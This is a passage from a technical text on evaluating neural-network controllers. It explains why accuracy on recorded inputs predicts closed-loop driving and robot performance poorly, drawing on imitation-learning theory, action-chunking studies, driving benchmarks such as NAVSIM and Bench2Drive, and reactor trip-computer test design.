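Let $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$. If a mistake had no effect on later inputs, the expected number of bad steps would be $0.001 \times 100 = 0.1$ per run. The bound is 10, a hundred times as many. The expected number reaches 10 when all the risk lies in the first step, with a 10 per cent chance of a mistake there that makes all 100 steps bad. If the risk is instead 0.001 at every step, 9.5 per cent of runs contain a mistake and the expected number is 4.9. The network's accuracy on the expert's states is 99.9 per cent in all these cases.

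The assumption that one mistake ruins everything afterwards is pessimistic, but the result does not depend on it entirely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. During training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own previous prediction. The formula they give fits a sequence of yes-or-no items, where a second mistake cancels the first:

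$$\frac{T}{2} + \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1 - (1 - 2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}.$$

With the same numbers, this comes to 4.7 mistakes, nearly as many as when recovery is impossible, because a second mistake is so rare that it seldom happens early enough to help.

### Measuring errors where the network goes

Ross and colleagues obtain a much smaller bound by measuring $\varepsilon$ in the states that the network itself reaches. Their derivation compares runs in which the network acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert then takes over. Moving the handover one step later changes one action. Let $u$ be the largest extra cost of a single wrong action when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The later handover then adds at most $u$ times the probability that the network's action differs from the expert's. Adding up the $T$ changes gives

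$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; u\,T\,\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the bound is $0.1\,u$. This is 0.1 if a wrong action causes only one bad step, and 0.5 if the expert needs five bad steps to recover. But if one wrong action puts the car in a ditch at the start of the run, $u$ is 100 and the bound is 10 again. The improvement therefore depends on whether the expert could recover from the network's mistakes.

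Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to train networks that do well by this measure. The first network learns from recordings of the expert. It then acts, and the expert gives the right action for each state the network reached. The next network learns from all the data collected so far, and the process repeats. If the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to $uT$, at least one of the resulting networks has an extra cost of at most $u\,T\,\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\varepsilon_N$ is the average error of the best single policy on all the states collected. This error may be larger than the error on the expert's states, because off-course states are often harder.

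A tester can also use the method by letting the network act, saving the states it reaches, asking an expert for the right action in each one, and counting the disagreements. The result is an average over points, like any test-set score, but 99.9 per cent accuracy on those states limits the extra cost to $0.1\,u$, while the same accuracy on the expert's states limits it only to 10. Collecting the states takes closed-loop runs, so the tester still has to build a simulator or use the real plant.

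*Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov--Poisson Plasmas* (2026) reports the same pattern in controllers for a plasma, a gas of charged particles that moves in its own electric field. When a controller learns only from the trajectory of the expert it imitates, its errors can grow exponentially with time. A low error on the controller's own trajectories limits this growth to a polynomial rate, provided that the control field doesn't change too abruptly from place to place.

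### When commands are continuous

In both bounds, an action is either right or wrong. This suits a program that chooses between a few moves in a game, but a steering angle can be any number in a range. If the expert steers by 2 degrees and the network by 2.001, the action counts as wrong, so $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 for almost any network. The bound $\varepsilon T^2$ is then about 10,000, although the total cost of a run cannot exceed 100.

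Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, asked what happens when the tester measures how far each action is from the expert's. Their assumptions seem favourable to the learner. The expert always does the same thing in the same state, and both the expert's rule and the plant respond smoothly. The plant is stable on its own and also under the expert's control. Stability here means that two copies of the system, started in states $x_1$ and $x_1'$ and given inputs $u_k$ and $u_k'$, satisfy

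$$\|x_{t+1} - x'_{t+1}\| \;\le\; C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1 - x_1'\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{\,t-k}\,\|u_k - u_k'\|, \qquad C \ge 1,\; 0 < \rho < 1.$$

The effect of any disturbance therefore decays exponentially, as it did with $a = 0.9$. However, the learner does not know the plant's equations. It receives only $n$ recordings of the expert and cannot experiment on the plant.

They call a policy simple if it has no memory, its average action varies smoothly with the state, and any random noise it adds is the same in every state. Most ordinary networks trained to predict an action from a state fit this description. The theorem says that there are families of control problems in which a learner can bring the error on the expert's states down to about $\varepsilon_n$, where $\varepsilon_n$ shrinks as $n$ grows. Yet for every method that produces simple policies, at least one problem in the family leads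 to an error in operation of at least

$$C_2\,\min\{\,1.05^{H}\varepsilon_n,\; 1/(ML^2)\,\},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $C_2$ is a constant, and $L$ and $M$ limit how steep and how curved the policy may be. Over 100 steps, $1.05^H$ is about 131. This is a statement about the worst problem in each family, so an ordinary lane-keeping task may behave far better.

One case of their construction shows where the growth comes from. It has two possible plants, each with two state variables, $p$ and $q$, and two commands, $u$ and $v$. Primes mark next-step values.

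$$\text{Plant 1:}\quad p' = 1.5\,p + 0.75\,q + u, \qquad q' = -0.75\,p + v$$

$$\text{Plant 2:}\quad p' = -0.875\,p + 0.75\,q + u, \qquad q' = v$$

Without commands, both plants settle back to zero. Each has an expert that brings it to rest in a single step. The expert for plant 1 uses $u = -1.5\,p - 0.75\,q$ and $v = 0.75\,p$, and the expert for plant 2 uses $u = 0.875\,p - 0.75\,q$ and $v = 0$. All the relevant recordings start with $p = 0$. In those states, both experts give the same commands and both plants respond identically, so it is impossible to determine from the recordings which plant the learner has.

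The learner can copy the response to $q$ perfectly but must guess the response to $p$. Near zero, a smooth policy without memory is nearly linear, so its command is about $u = a\,p - 0.75\,q$ for some number $a$. This gives $p' = (1.5 + a)\,p$ on plant 1 and $p' = (a - 0.875)\,p$ on plant 2. To keep $p$ from growing, $a$ must be at most $-0.5$ on plant 1 and at least $-0.125$ on plant 2, so no single value works for both. The best compromise is $a = -0.3125$, which makes the size of $p$ grow by 18.75 per cent per step on either plant. An error in $p$ therefore grows about 31-fold in 20 steps. In the full construction, a harder part of the task causes the initial error.

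If every point in the test set has $p = 0$, the network makes no error for any value of $a$, so adding more such points would not help. The network also causes the instability itself, because copying the expert's response to $q$ cancels the link between the variables that kept plant 1 stable.

The lower bound does not cover policies that break one of the conditions for simplicity. In the example, a policy could use $a = -1.5$ in one step and $a = 0.875$ in the next. One of these values is correct for each plant, so $p$ reaches zero within two steps, and the wrong value enlarges the slip 2.375-fold for only one step. A policy with memory could identify the plant from its last step. Choosing between the two values by coin toss also works in most runs, as does switching abruptly between them depending on the size of $p$. Simchowitz and colleagues found in simulations that diffusion policies,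 networks that produce actions by gradually refining random noise, did better than ordinary policies on this kind of problem.

Ordinary imitation learning also provably avoids exponential error growth if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough over the possible states. A learner that knows the plant's equations could also rule out every policy that would make the plant unstable. But if the plant is unstable on its own and its equations are unknown, no policy trained only on the expert's recordings is safe in every case, even with memory and randomness. The lower bound on the worst-case error is then proportional to $2^H\varepsilon_n$, where $H$ is the number of steps, until it reaches a fixed ceiling. For $\varepsilon_n = 0.001$, the bound reaches about 1 after ten steps, ignoring the constant factor. The proof requires a plant with many state variables, at least 43 for a run of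 100 steps.

### Predicting several actions at once

Many robot networks now predict a short series of actions, called a chunk, from one observation. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk before the next observation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can prevent the error growth that Simchowitz and colleagues describe. While the robot carries out a chunk, it does not react to its own deviations, so it cannot amplify them. If the plant is stable by itself, the deviations shrink during the chunk. With $\rho = 0.9$ and a chunk of ten actions, about a third of a deviation is left at the next observation.

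One theorem shows that if the plant is stable and the network carries out long enough chunks of actions between observations, the error over the whole run is at most a constant times the error on the expert's states, however long the run is. Predicting ten actions and using only the first does not give this guarantee. In an experiment by the same researchers, networks trained to hang up a tool with a simulated robot arm succeeded much more often when the arm carried out slightly more actions between observations, with nothing else changed.

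For a plant that is not stable by itself, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the expert's actions while recording. The plant receives the noisy action, but the training data contain the action without the noise. The recordings then show how the expert recovers. Zhang and colleagues also keep some recordings made without noise, because the noise shifts the expert's average path.

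Other researchers doubt that compounding errors are the main reason chunks work. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared chunks with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier.

| Simulated tasks | One action from the current observation | Chunks | One action from an older observation |
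|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 manipulation tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% |
| Tool Hang (one precise task) | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% |

Delayed policies matched or outperformed chunked policies on the first set, even though they make as many decisions as single-action policies. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that the age of the observation matters more than the number of decisions. Older observations help partly because human demonstrators pause and hesitate, which is easier to predict from a slightly older image. They also help with compounding errors, because they come from a time when the robot had strayed less. On Tool Hang, the researchers attribute the remaining advantage of chunks to averaging, because a chunked policy combines predictions from observations of different ages.

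This is consistent with the equation in which one cycle of delay made the car oscillate, because that controller was designed to act immediately, while these policies learned from the start what the expert does several steps after an observation. Lazzati and colleagues' theorem also assumes a plant without random disturbances. If a gust of wind arrived after the observation, the policy would leave it uncorrected for the length of the delay.

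Their theorem gives a worst-case growth of about $(k+1)^{H/k}$, where $k$ is the number of actions executed per chunk or the number of steps of delay. For $H = 100$ and $k = 50$, that is 2,601, compared with $2^{100}$ for a policy that acts on the current observation. If the robot's commands are target positions that its motors reach by themselves, growth is far slower, proportional to $H^2$ for single actions and $H^2/k$ for chunks or delays.

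*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) also found that compounding errors played a limited role. They strongly affected the best number of actions per chunk only with the smallest training set, 100 demonstrations, and had a modest effect with more than 200. More demonstrations cover more of the states a robot can stray into, which fits the example with the wider familiar band.

### When the loop absorbs a wrong output

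Engineers use feedback because it corrects errors, so a network can fail many single-point tests and still drive well. With $a = 0.9$, for example, a single wrong command that moves the car half a metre to one side leaves an offset of less than five centimetres after 22 cycles, provided that the other commands are right.

The number of wrong commands a loop can tolerate depends on their size and spacing. Suppose a fraction $a = 0.9$ of the car's offset remains after each cycle, each wrong command moves the car 30 centimetres to the left, and 10 out of every 100 commands are wrong. If one comes every ten cycles, the offset never exceeds 46 centimetres. If all ten come in a row, the seventh takes the car past the 1.5-metre limit. A constant error of size $d$ per cycle leads to an offset of at most $d/(1-a)$, so this loop can tolerate up to 15 centimetres per cycle indefinitely. A tester needs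 to know $a$ to calculate this tolerance, and $a$ often depends partly on how the network itself responds to an offset.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove a general version. If the loop with the trained network in it is stable in the sense defined above, the extra cost of a run is at most

$$\frac{C}{1-\rho}\,(2 + L)$$

times the sum of the network's average errors on the expert's states, where $L$ limits how steeply the network's output changes with the state. For $C = 1$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $L = 1$, the factor is 30, and it does not grow with the length of the run. For such a loop, a small point error does imply a small error in operation. The condition concerns the loop with the trained network, though. In the example with two plants, each plant was stable by itself and under its own expert, and the trained network still made at least one of them unstable.

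The plant must also stay where recovery is possible. Consider an unstable plant with $e_{t+1} = 1.2\,e_t + u_t$ and a motor that can move it by at most 0.1 per cycle. Full correction reduces an offset of 0.4 to 0.38, and the plant gradually returns to zero if the correction continues. An offset of 0.6 grows to 0.62 even with full correction, so no controller can bring the plant back to zero. If a single wrong output pushes the offset past 0.5, the run fails even if every later output is perfect.

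Wrong outputs do the least harm when something other than the network keeps the plant stable. Zhang and colleagues give the example of robot arms in which the network only chooses target positions and a fast conventional controller moves the arm to each one. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a plant that was stable but designed to be difficult, and random commands did better over a long run than every trained policy they tried. The random commands were wrong at almost every point and caused larger errors at first, but they did not depend on the state, so the plant's own stability kept the errors from growing.

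Designers can't count on a trained network to provide this stability. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) reports measurements of how errors spread from individual states in robot systems trained by imitation, both while the robot carries out a chunk of actions and when it keeps re-observing. Errors clearly shrank from few states, and they often grew from those where the growth rate could be determined. The rate also depended on how long the researchers followed the error, because many errors grew quickly at first and then levelled off. A short test run can therefore overstate the eventual damage from a wrong output. It can also understate the damage, since in a loop with $a = 1.05$ a run of 20 cycles would show an offset of only 33 centimetres and miss the failure that follows.

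## How well single-point scores predict closed-loop results

Feedback can amplify a network's small errors or correct its large ones, and a test-set score alone is not enough to tell which will happen. Researchers have therefore scored the same networks on recorded inputs and in control of a simulated car, and compared the results.

### Steering networks tested twice

*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) made an early controlled comparison with two of the Udacity steering networks. In 2021, Ul Haq and colleagues extended it to three networks and 90 scenarios. Each scenario fixed up to 32 attributes, such as road type, weather and the car's speed. The 90 scenarios were just enough to include every compatible pair of attribute values at least once.

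For each scenario, the simulator produced a series of images labelled with the steering angle the road required. The network's mean error on those images was its single-point score. The researchers then let the network steer through the same scenario and recorded the car's greatest distance from the lane centre. Both tests used the same road, weather and image style, so these can't explain any disagreement between the results.

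A drive passed if the car stayed within about one metre of the lane centre, and a point score passed if the mean error was below 2.5 degrees. Ul Haq and colleagues derived the 2.5-degree limit from the one-metre limit. They took 2.7 seconds as a cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time, in which a car at 30 kilometres per hour covers 22.5 metres. Over that distance, a heading error of 2.5 degrees moves the car about one metre sideways. The conversion is rough, because a wrong steering angle keeps changing the heading. The researchers report that halving the limit to 1.25 degrees changes the counts but not the conclusion.

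| Network | Both pass | Point score passes, drive fails | Point score fails, drive passes | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The single-point and closed-loop verdicts differed in 45.5 per cent of scenarios for Autumn, 63.3 per cent for Chauffeur and 60.0 per cent for Komanda. In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the point score was more optimistic. Both exceptions were close to the limits, and Ul Haq and colleagues found that the car stayed within a metre or so only because the road was short. In the 2019 study of 50 scenarios, the verdicts differed in 44 per cent for Autumn and 34 per cent for Chauffeur, and the point score was more optimistic every time.

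In one scenario, the error on every image was below one degree, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre because the small errors added up over the drive.

A passing point score was a poor predictor of a successful drive. Across the three networks, 224 of the 270 drives failed (83 per cent), and among the 194 drives with a passing point score, 150 failed (77 per cent). A failing point score was more informative, since 74 of those 76 drives failed. The networks did badly partly because the scenarios included snow, rain and fog, whereas the competition's test video shows only sunny weather. A failing point score might be a false alarm much more often for a network that rarely leaves its lane.

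The disagreement rate also depends on which scenarios are chosen. Chauffeur's disagreement rate rose from 34 to 63 per cent between the two studies, although the limits stayed the same.

If testers knew in advance where single-point and closed-loop tests agree, they could skip the simulation there. Ul Haq and colleagues looked for such conditions in more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours to simulate. Their best rule for predicting agreement was right only 71 per cent of the time, and the rules differed between networks. On curved roads, the two tests disagreed in about 95 per cent of scenarios for Autumn but agreed in slightly more than half for Chauffeur, because Chauffeur steers badly on curves in both tests.

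### Distance from the human driver's path

When a network outputs a planned path instead of a steering angle, testers often score the plan by its displacement error, the average distance between the planned positions and the human driver's positions at the same times.

According to Ul Haq and colleagues, Codevilla, Lopez and colleagues found only a weak correlation between driving performance and prediction error measured against a human driver in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-Based Driving Models* (2018). The correlation improved when they added test images from cameras turned 30 degrees to the left and right. These images resemble what a car's camera records when the car points the wrong way, so they bring the test set closer to the states that a network's own mistakes lead to.

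*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts two later findings. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues reported in 2023 that displacement error did not correlate meaningfully with closed-loop driving. In a planning competition that year, the entry with the best open-loop score drove poorly in closed loop. In 2024, Li, Yu and colleagues showed that a simple network could match the best open-loop scores on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, using only the car's own speed and acceleration and no information about the road or traffic.

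Wang and colleagues then compared published results for newer planners. The closed-loop figures come from Bench2Drive, a benchmark with 220 short routes in the driving simulator CARLA. A planner's score for a route is the percentage it completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. A car that finishes the route but hits another vehicle (factor 0.60) and runs a red light (0.70) gets $100 \times 0.60 \times 0.70 = 42$. The driving score is the average over all routes.

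| Planner | Displacement error | Driving score | Rank by error (1 = lowest) | Rank by driving score (1 = lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 1.70 | 23.6 | 7 | 1 |
| UniAD | 0.73 | 37.7 | 1 | 2 |
| VAD | 0.91 | 39.4 | 3 | 3 |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 | 39.9 | 5 | 4 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 | 42.9 | 6 | 5 |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 | 52.8 | 2 | 6 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 | 65.9 | 4 | 7 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two such orders agree. For $n$ planners, with $d_i$ the difference between planner $i$'s two ranks, it is

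$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. A low error should go with a high driving score, so a perfect predictor would give −1 here. Wang and colleagues report −0.36. However, the squared differences in the table add up to 64, which gives

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 64}{7 \times 48} \approx -0.14.$$

Neither value is statistically significant. With seven planners, the correlation would have to reach about 0.79 in absolute value to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so the sample is too small to rule out a moderate relation. Removing TCP alone changes the sign of the correlation, to about +0.37, which means that planners with larger errors tend to drive better. VAD and Hydra-NeXt have nearly equal errors, but their driving scores differ by 26 points.

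### Scores that carry out the plan

Guan and colleagues describe a move towards benchmarks that measure progress, collisions and rule compliance instead of closeness to a recorded path. One of these is NAVSIM, which Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues introduced in 2024. The planner receives one real recorded moment and returns a plan for the next four seconds. NAVSIM then moves a simulated car along the plan, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, and calculates

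$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}.$$

$NC$ drops to zero, or to one half in some cases, if the car causes a collision, and $DAC$ drops to zero if it leaves the drivable area. The other terms reward a safe time to collision ($TTC$), comfort ($C$) and progress along the route ($EP$). A safe and comfortable plan that makes 80 per cent of the possible progress scores $(5 + 2 + 4)/12 = 0.92$. A plan that takes the car onto the pavement scores zero, even if it stays close to the human driver's path.

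Wang and colleagues found eight planners with published results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. Their printed values give a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two scores, and only three of the 28 pairs of planners rank in a different order on the two benchmarks. With only eight planners, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98, so the result supports a positive relation but leaves its strength uncertain. The planners also differ in their cameras, network sizes and training data, and a single planner's driving score can vary by about five points between runs.

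Eight planners are also too few to show which formula is best. Wang and colleagues propose a shorter score, $NC \times DAC \times EP$, which also reaches 0.90, but so does $DAC + EP$. They chose these terms after seeing the same eight results.

SafeDrive, one of the eight planners, had the best scores for collisions, drivable area and time to collision. It came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution, which leads to penalties for slow driving, but this is doubtful. SafeDrive's progress score was 84.3, higher than those of the two planners that overtook it, Hydra-NeXt (81.8) and VADv2 (82.3). Wang and colleagues also say that the version of Bench2Drive behind these results records slow driving separately and leaves it out of the driving score.

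NAVSIM predicts driving better than displacement error does, but this doesn't show that point testing only needs a better formula, because NAVSIM's test is already a short trajectory. A simulated car moves for four seconds, and the oracle checks whether it crashed or left the road. The network acts only once, though, because it never receives the view from where its plan has taken the car. The test therefore doesn't measure how the network would react to the results of its own plan.

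### A second plan from off the path

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten et al., 2025) adds one such reaction. In the first of its two stages, the planner receives a moment from a real recorded drive, and a simulated car follows its plan for four seconds. This is much like NAVSIM, except that other vehicles react to the simulated car.

Before the test, the researchers prepared the Stage 2 images by reconstructing each recorded scene in three dimensions and rendering it from positions around the point the human driver had reached after four seconds. These positions are half a metre apart sideways, up to two metres on either side, and five metres apart along the road. The planner makes a new four-second plan from each position, and the method scores each plan separately.

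The Stage 2 scores then count according to how close their starting positions are to the place where the car ended Stage 1. If $\hat{x}$ is that place and $x_i$ a prepared position, the weight is

$$w_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_i - \hat{x}\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma^2 = 0.1.$$

With distances in metres, a position half a metre away counts 29 per cent as much as one at $\hat{x}$, and a position one metre away counts less than 1 per cent as much. In practice, the nearest one or two positions determine the Stage 2 score. The final score is the Stage 1 score multiplied by this weighted average, so a bad enough failure in either stage reduces it to zero.

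Cao and colleagues compared several open-loop scores with scores from eight-second closed-loop drives for 83 planners, 37 rule-based and 46 learned. They used Pearson's correlation $r$, which measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. Predicting closed-loop scores from that line gives a typical error of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the spread of the closed-loop scores.

| Open-loop score | Correlation with closed-loop score | Typical prediction error, as a share of the spread |
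|---|---|---|
| Displacement error | Almost none | About 100% |
| One plan, carried out and judged | 0.83 | 56% |
| Two stages | 0.89 | 46% |

Most of the improvement came from carrying out the plan and judging the result. The simulated motion and the new formula were introduced together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The formula also makes a high correlation more likely, because Cao and colleagues removed three components that their closed-loop simulator could not measure, leaving two scores that measure largely the same things. The 83 planners are variants of only five types, including very simple ones that keep a constant speed or acceleration. Including such weak planners makes a high correlation easier to reach.

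An eight-second closed-loop drive at ten cycles a second calls the planner 80 times. Pseudo-simulation calls it 13 times on average, once in Stage 1 and 12 times in Stage 2, and the Stage 2 calls can run in parallel. With only a quarter of the prepared positions, the correlation was still above 0.85. However, the method follows the planner's error through only one new decision, so it cannot show a swing that grows over 50 cycles, as in the example with delayed steering. Preparing a scene takes one to two hours of computation, but the same images can be reused for every planner.

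In the comparison with closed-loop driving, the planners received the true positions of other road users and a detailed map, so the comparison did not test the rendered images. Cao and colleagues checked the images separately with a camera-based planner.

| Images | Quality of the planner's map of its surroundings | Plan score |
|---|---|---|
| Real, on the human driver's path | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Rendered, same positions | 37.6 | 61.0 |
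| Rendered, off the path | 36.9 | 44.2 |

Rendering alone hardly changed the plan score. Moving the car off the human driver's path lowered the score by more than a quarter, even though the planner's perception was almost as accurate as before. Testing only on that path would not have shown this drop. Some of it may reflect harder starting positions, but Cao and colleagues attribute most of it to the unfamiliar states.

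### Within a family and across architectures

Point scores may predict driving better when the networks resemble one another. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo, a company that operates self-driving taxis, by Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025). As Waymo's researchers gave one family of models more data and computation, open-loop loss and closed-loop failures followed a regular curve, which Wang and colleagues write as

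$$\eta(C) = aC^b + K.$$

In scaling laws of this kind, $C$ usually stands for training computation and $b$ is negative, so the failure rate $\eta$ falls steadily towards a lower limit $K$ as computation increases. According to Wang and colleagues, the relation does not hold across different architectures.

A likely reason is that members of a family share the same inputs, output format and software for turning plans into commands. They may also respond to an offset in similar ways, so a lower loss mostly means smaller errors in nearly the same loop. Two unrelated planners with equal loss can respond quite differently to their own errors. Open-loop scores are therefore more useful to a development team comparing successive versions of one network than to a buyer comparing products from different companies.

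*DriveHierarchy* (2026) covers a more varied group of networks. All 15 are vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text. The open-loop part has 14,000 questions about recorded driving scenes. In the closed-loop part, each model drives through 100 simulated scenarios and replies four times a second with a steering value and a target speed.

| Open-loop questions | Rank correlation with closed-loop driving |
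|---|---|
| Recognising and locating objects in the current scene | 0.664 |
| Combining information from several cameras or moments | 0.596 |
| Predicting behaviour and putting events in order | 0.418 |

With 15 models, a correlation must reach about 0.52 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so the correlation for prediction is compatible with no relation. Ranking the models by their overall open-loop score gives a correlation of about 0.63. Models with nearly the same score can drive very differently. Gemma-3, with 27 billion parameters, scored 49.5 on the questions and 12.6 on driving, while Qwen3-VL, with 32 billion, scored 49.6 and 3.5.

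Nine of the 15 models had driving scores below 1.3. Each model drove each scenario only once, so the order among those nine may be largely due to chance. This noise may have lowered all three correlations. Answering questions is also less like driving than predicting steering or planning a path is, so moderate correlations are unsurprising.

### Ranking planners and showing that one is safe

A rank correlation depends only on the order of the results. If all eight planners that Wang and colleagues compared had scored half as high on Bench2Drive, the correlation with NAVSIM would still be 0.90. A high correlation can therefore help a developer choose between planners, but it doesn't show that any of them drives safely.

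SparseDriveV2 had the highest driving score of the eight, 89, and ranked second on NAVSIM. It completed 70 per cent of the 220 routes without an infraction. On the other 66, it broke a rule, had a collision or did not finish. On NAVSIM, it scored 98.5 out of 100 for avoiding collisions.

Part of the difference comes from the length of the run. Suppose a planner avoids a collision in 98.5 per cent of four-second plans, and that the plans fail independently. Two minutes contain 30 plans, so its chance of avoiding a collision throughout is $0.985^{30}$, or about 64 per cent. For a planner at 99.5 per cent, the chance is about 86 per cent, so a difference of one percentage point in the short test becomes 22 points over two minutes. A tester cannot simply convert one figure into the other, because real plans are not independent and benchmark scenes are often harder than ordinary driving.

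To judge safety from an open-loop score, a tester would have to know which value separates safe from unsafe planners. Ul Haq and colleagues calculated such a limit from the car's motion, but most of the drives that met it still failed. A tester could set a better limit from closed-loop results, but would have to run those tests first, and the limit may not hold for a network with a different architecture.

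### Wrong outputs with little effect

An open-loop score can also underestimate a model's closed-loop performance, because the rest of the system may stop a wrong output from doing damage. The models in *DriveHierarchy* output steering as a number between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right), but the software around them lets the applied value change by at most 0.12 per reply. If a model going straight outputs full right once by mistake, the car receives 0.12. The steering would reach its limit only after nine such replies in a row, which would take a little over two seconds. If a reply is unreadable, the software keeps the last valid command.

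Some errors in a network's outputs do not affect steering. When Cao and colleagues replaced real images with rendered ones, the camera-based planner's map of its surroundings became clearly worse, but its plan score fell by only 1.3 points. The planner produces the map as an additional output, so errors in it need not affect the plan. A tester who measured only the map would have overestimated the harm.

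Codevilla and colleagues found that mean absolute error predicted driving performance better than mean squared error, which gives more weight to rare, large mistakes. This may be because the closed loop corrected many of those mistakes, although other explanations are possible.

None of these studies inserted a single wrong output into an otherwise correct drive and followed the car afterwards, so they do not show how often a closed loop recovers from one mistake. In Ul Haq and colleagues' results, only two of the 76 drives with failing point scores passed in closed loop. But those scores are averages over whole sequences, so an isolated mistake hardly changes them, and a failing score, which is a mean error of more than 2.5 degrees, usually takes many wrong outputs.

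### What point tests do well

The main advantage of single-point scores is speed. A single simulated drive took Ul Haq and colleagues up to 20 or 30 minutes on a desktop computer with a fast graphics card. A tester can score thousands of recorded images in any order and on many computers at once, whereas a drive has to proceed step by step.

This makes point tests useful for rejecting networks early. If Ul Haq and colleagues had simulated only the drives with passing point scores, they would have skipped 76 of 270 simulations and saved up to 38 hours, but missed two drives that passed in simulation. They would still have needed to run the other 194 simulations to find the 150 failures among them.

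Point tests are also repeatable. A network without built-in randomness gives the same outputs for the same recorded inputs, so any change in the score comes from a change in the network or its software. Wang and colleagues mention that closed-loop scores vary by about five points between runs. Variation of that size can hide a small improvement.

For the same reason, a tester can change one feature of an image and leave everything else the same. To test whether colour mattered to their networks, Ul Haq and colleagues converted the test images to greyscale. The predicted steering angles changed by no more than 0.006 degrees on average. In closed loop, the two drives would eventually differ in more than colour.

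Recorded tests can also use real images, and can include pictures of dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk. Using real images avoids the differences between real and simulated ones, which can affect a network's measured error. When Ul Haq and colleagues matched simulated sequences to real ones, Chauffeur's mean error differed by more than 2.5 degrees in about a third of the pairs, and in each of these it was larger on the simulated images.

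Scoring each task separately can also locate a fault. In *DriveHierarchy*, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL had a driving score of 0.9, but that score alone did not show why it drove poorly. In open-loop tests, it scored 1 for locating an object from a description, compared with 67 for the best model. Further training on recorded examples of this and its other weak tasks raised its driving score to 8.0, although the training included no closed-loop driving.

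However, the size of an open-loop improvement was a poor guide to the improvement in driving. Training on two tasks that combine views or relate objects raised the overall open-loop score by 0.4 points and the driving score to 5.2. Training on predicting other road users' behaviour raised the open-loop score by 7.1 points but the driving score to only 4.6. These results come from one model and one run per scenario, so the difference between 5.2 and 4.6 may be chance. Even if the two driving scores were equal, the much larger open-loop gain would have brought no extra improvement in driving.

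## How a set of test trajectories is built

For each test trajectory, the tester has to decide how long the run lasts, where it starts, what happens during it and how to judge it. Nuclear engineers worked out how to make these decisions for conventional software long before neural networks were common in control loops. Most of their procedure also works for learned controllers, but their use of precomputed inputs usually does not.

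Canada's CANDU 6 reactors have two independent shutdown systems. Each has three channels of instruments and computers that monitor quantities such as coolant flow, pressure and boiler level, and compare them with limits called setpoints. A channel's computer signals a shutdown, or trip, when a measurement passes its setpoint, and the reactor shuts down when at least two of the three channels signal a trip. *A CATHENA-Based Approach To The Development Of Shutdown System Reliability Test Profiles* (Baxter, Ranger and colleagues, 2007) describes how Atomic Energy of Canada (AECL), which designed the reactor, built trajectories for testing these trip computers. The method was still under development, and the paper reports no test results.

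### Length and starting state

Each AECL test run simulates one accident, from the signals of a plant working normally to signals that require a trip. Most runs last about ten seconds, but some accidents take three minutes to push a signal past its setpoint. If the tester stopped every run after ten seconds, those slower accidents would end before a trip was required.

For software that operates in missions, Strigini and Littlewood recommend making each run a whole mission, or a phase of one if the phases are independent. If that takes too long, testers can divide the operation at renewal points, after which the software's behaviour no longer depends on what happened before. A reset can create such a point.

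When test time is fixed, longer runs mean fewer runs. Suppose one mission in five is of a type on which the software often fails, and nobody knows what distinguishes it. Three long runs drawn at random have a 51 per cent chance ($0.8^3$) of all missing that type. For 30 shorter runs, each from a different mission, the chance is about 0.1 per cent. However, each run must be long enough for the slowest failure to develop, such as the earlier example of an offset that grows by 5 per cent per cycle.

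During the period of normal operation before the accident, the tester can check that the computer doesn't trip without cause, and the software's memory fills with realistic values. For Chauffeur, this period has to supply 100 images before any command depends entirely on the test's input.

### From 15 simulations to 10,000 profiles

In AECL's earliest tests, each signal moved in a straight line from its normal value to its trip value, with little regard for the other signals. In a real pipe break, pressure, flow and water level change together. A later method used a plant model and varied the signals widely, but many runs ended without requiring a trip, and engineers had to analyse the results at length and do more tests.

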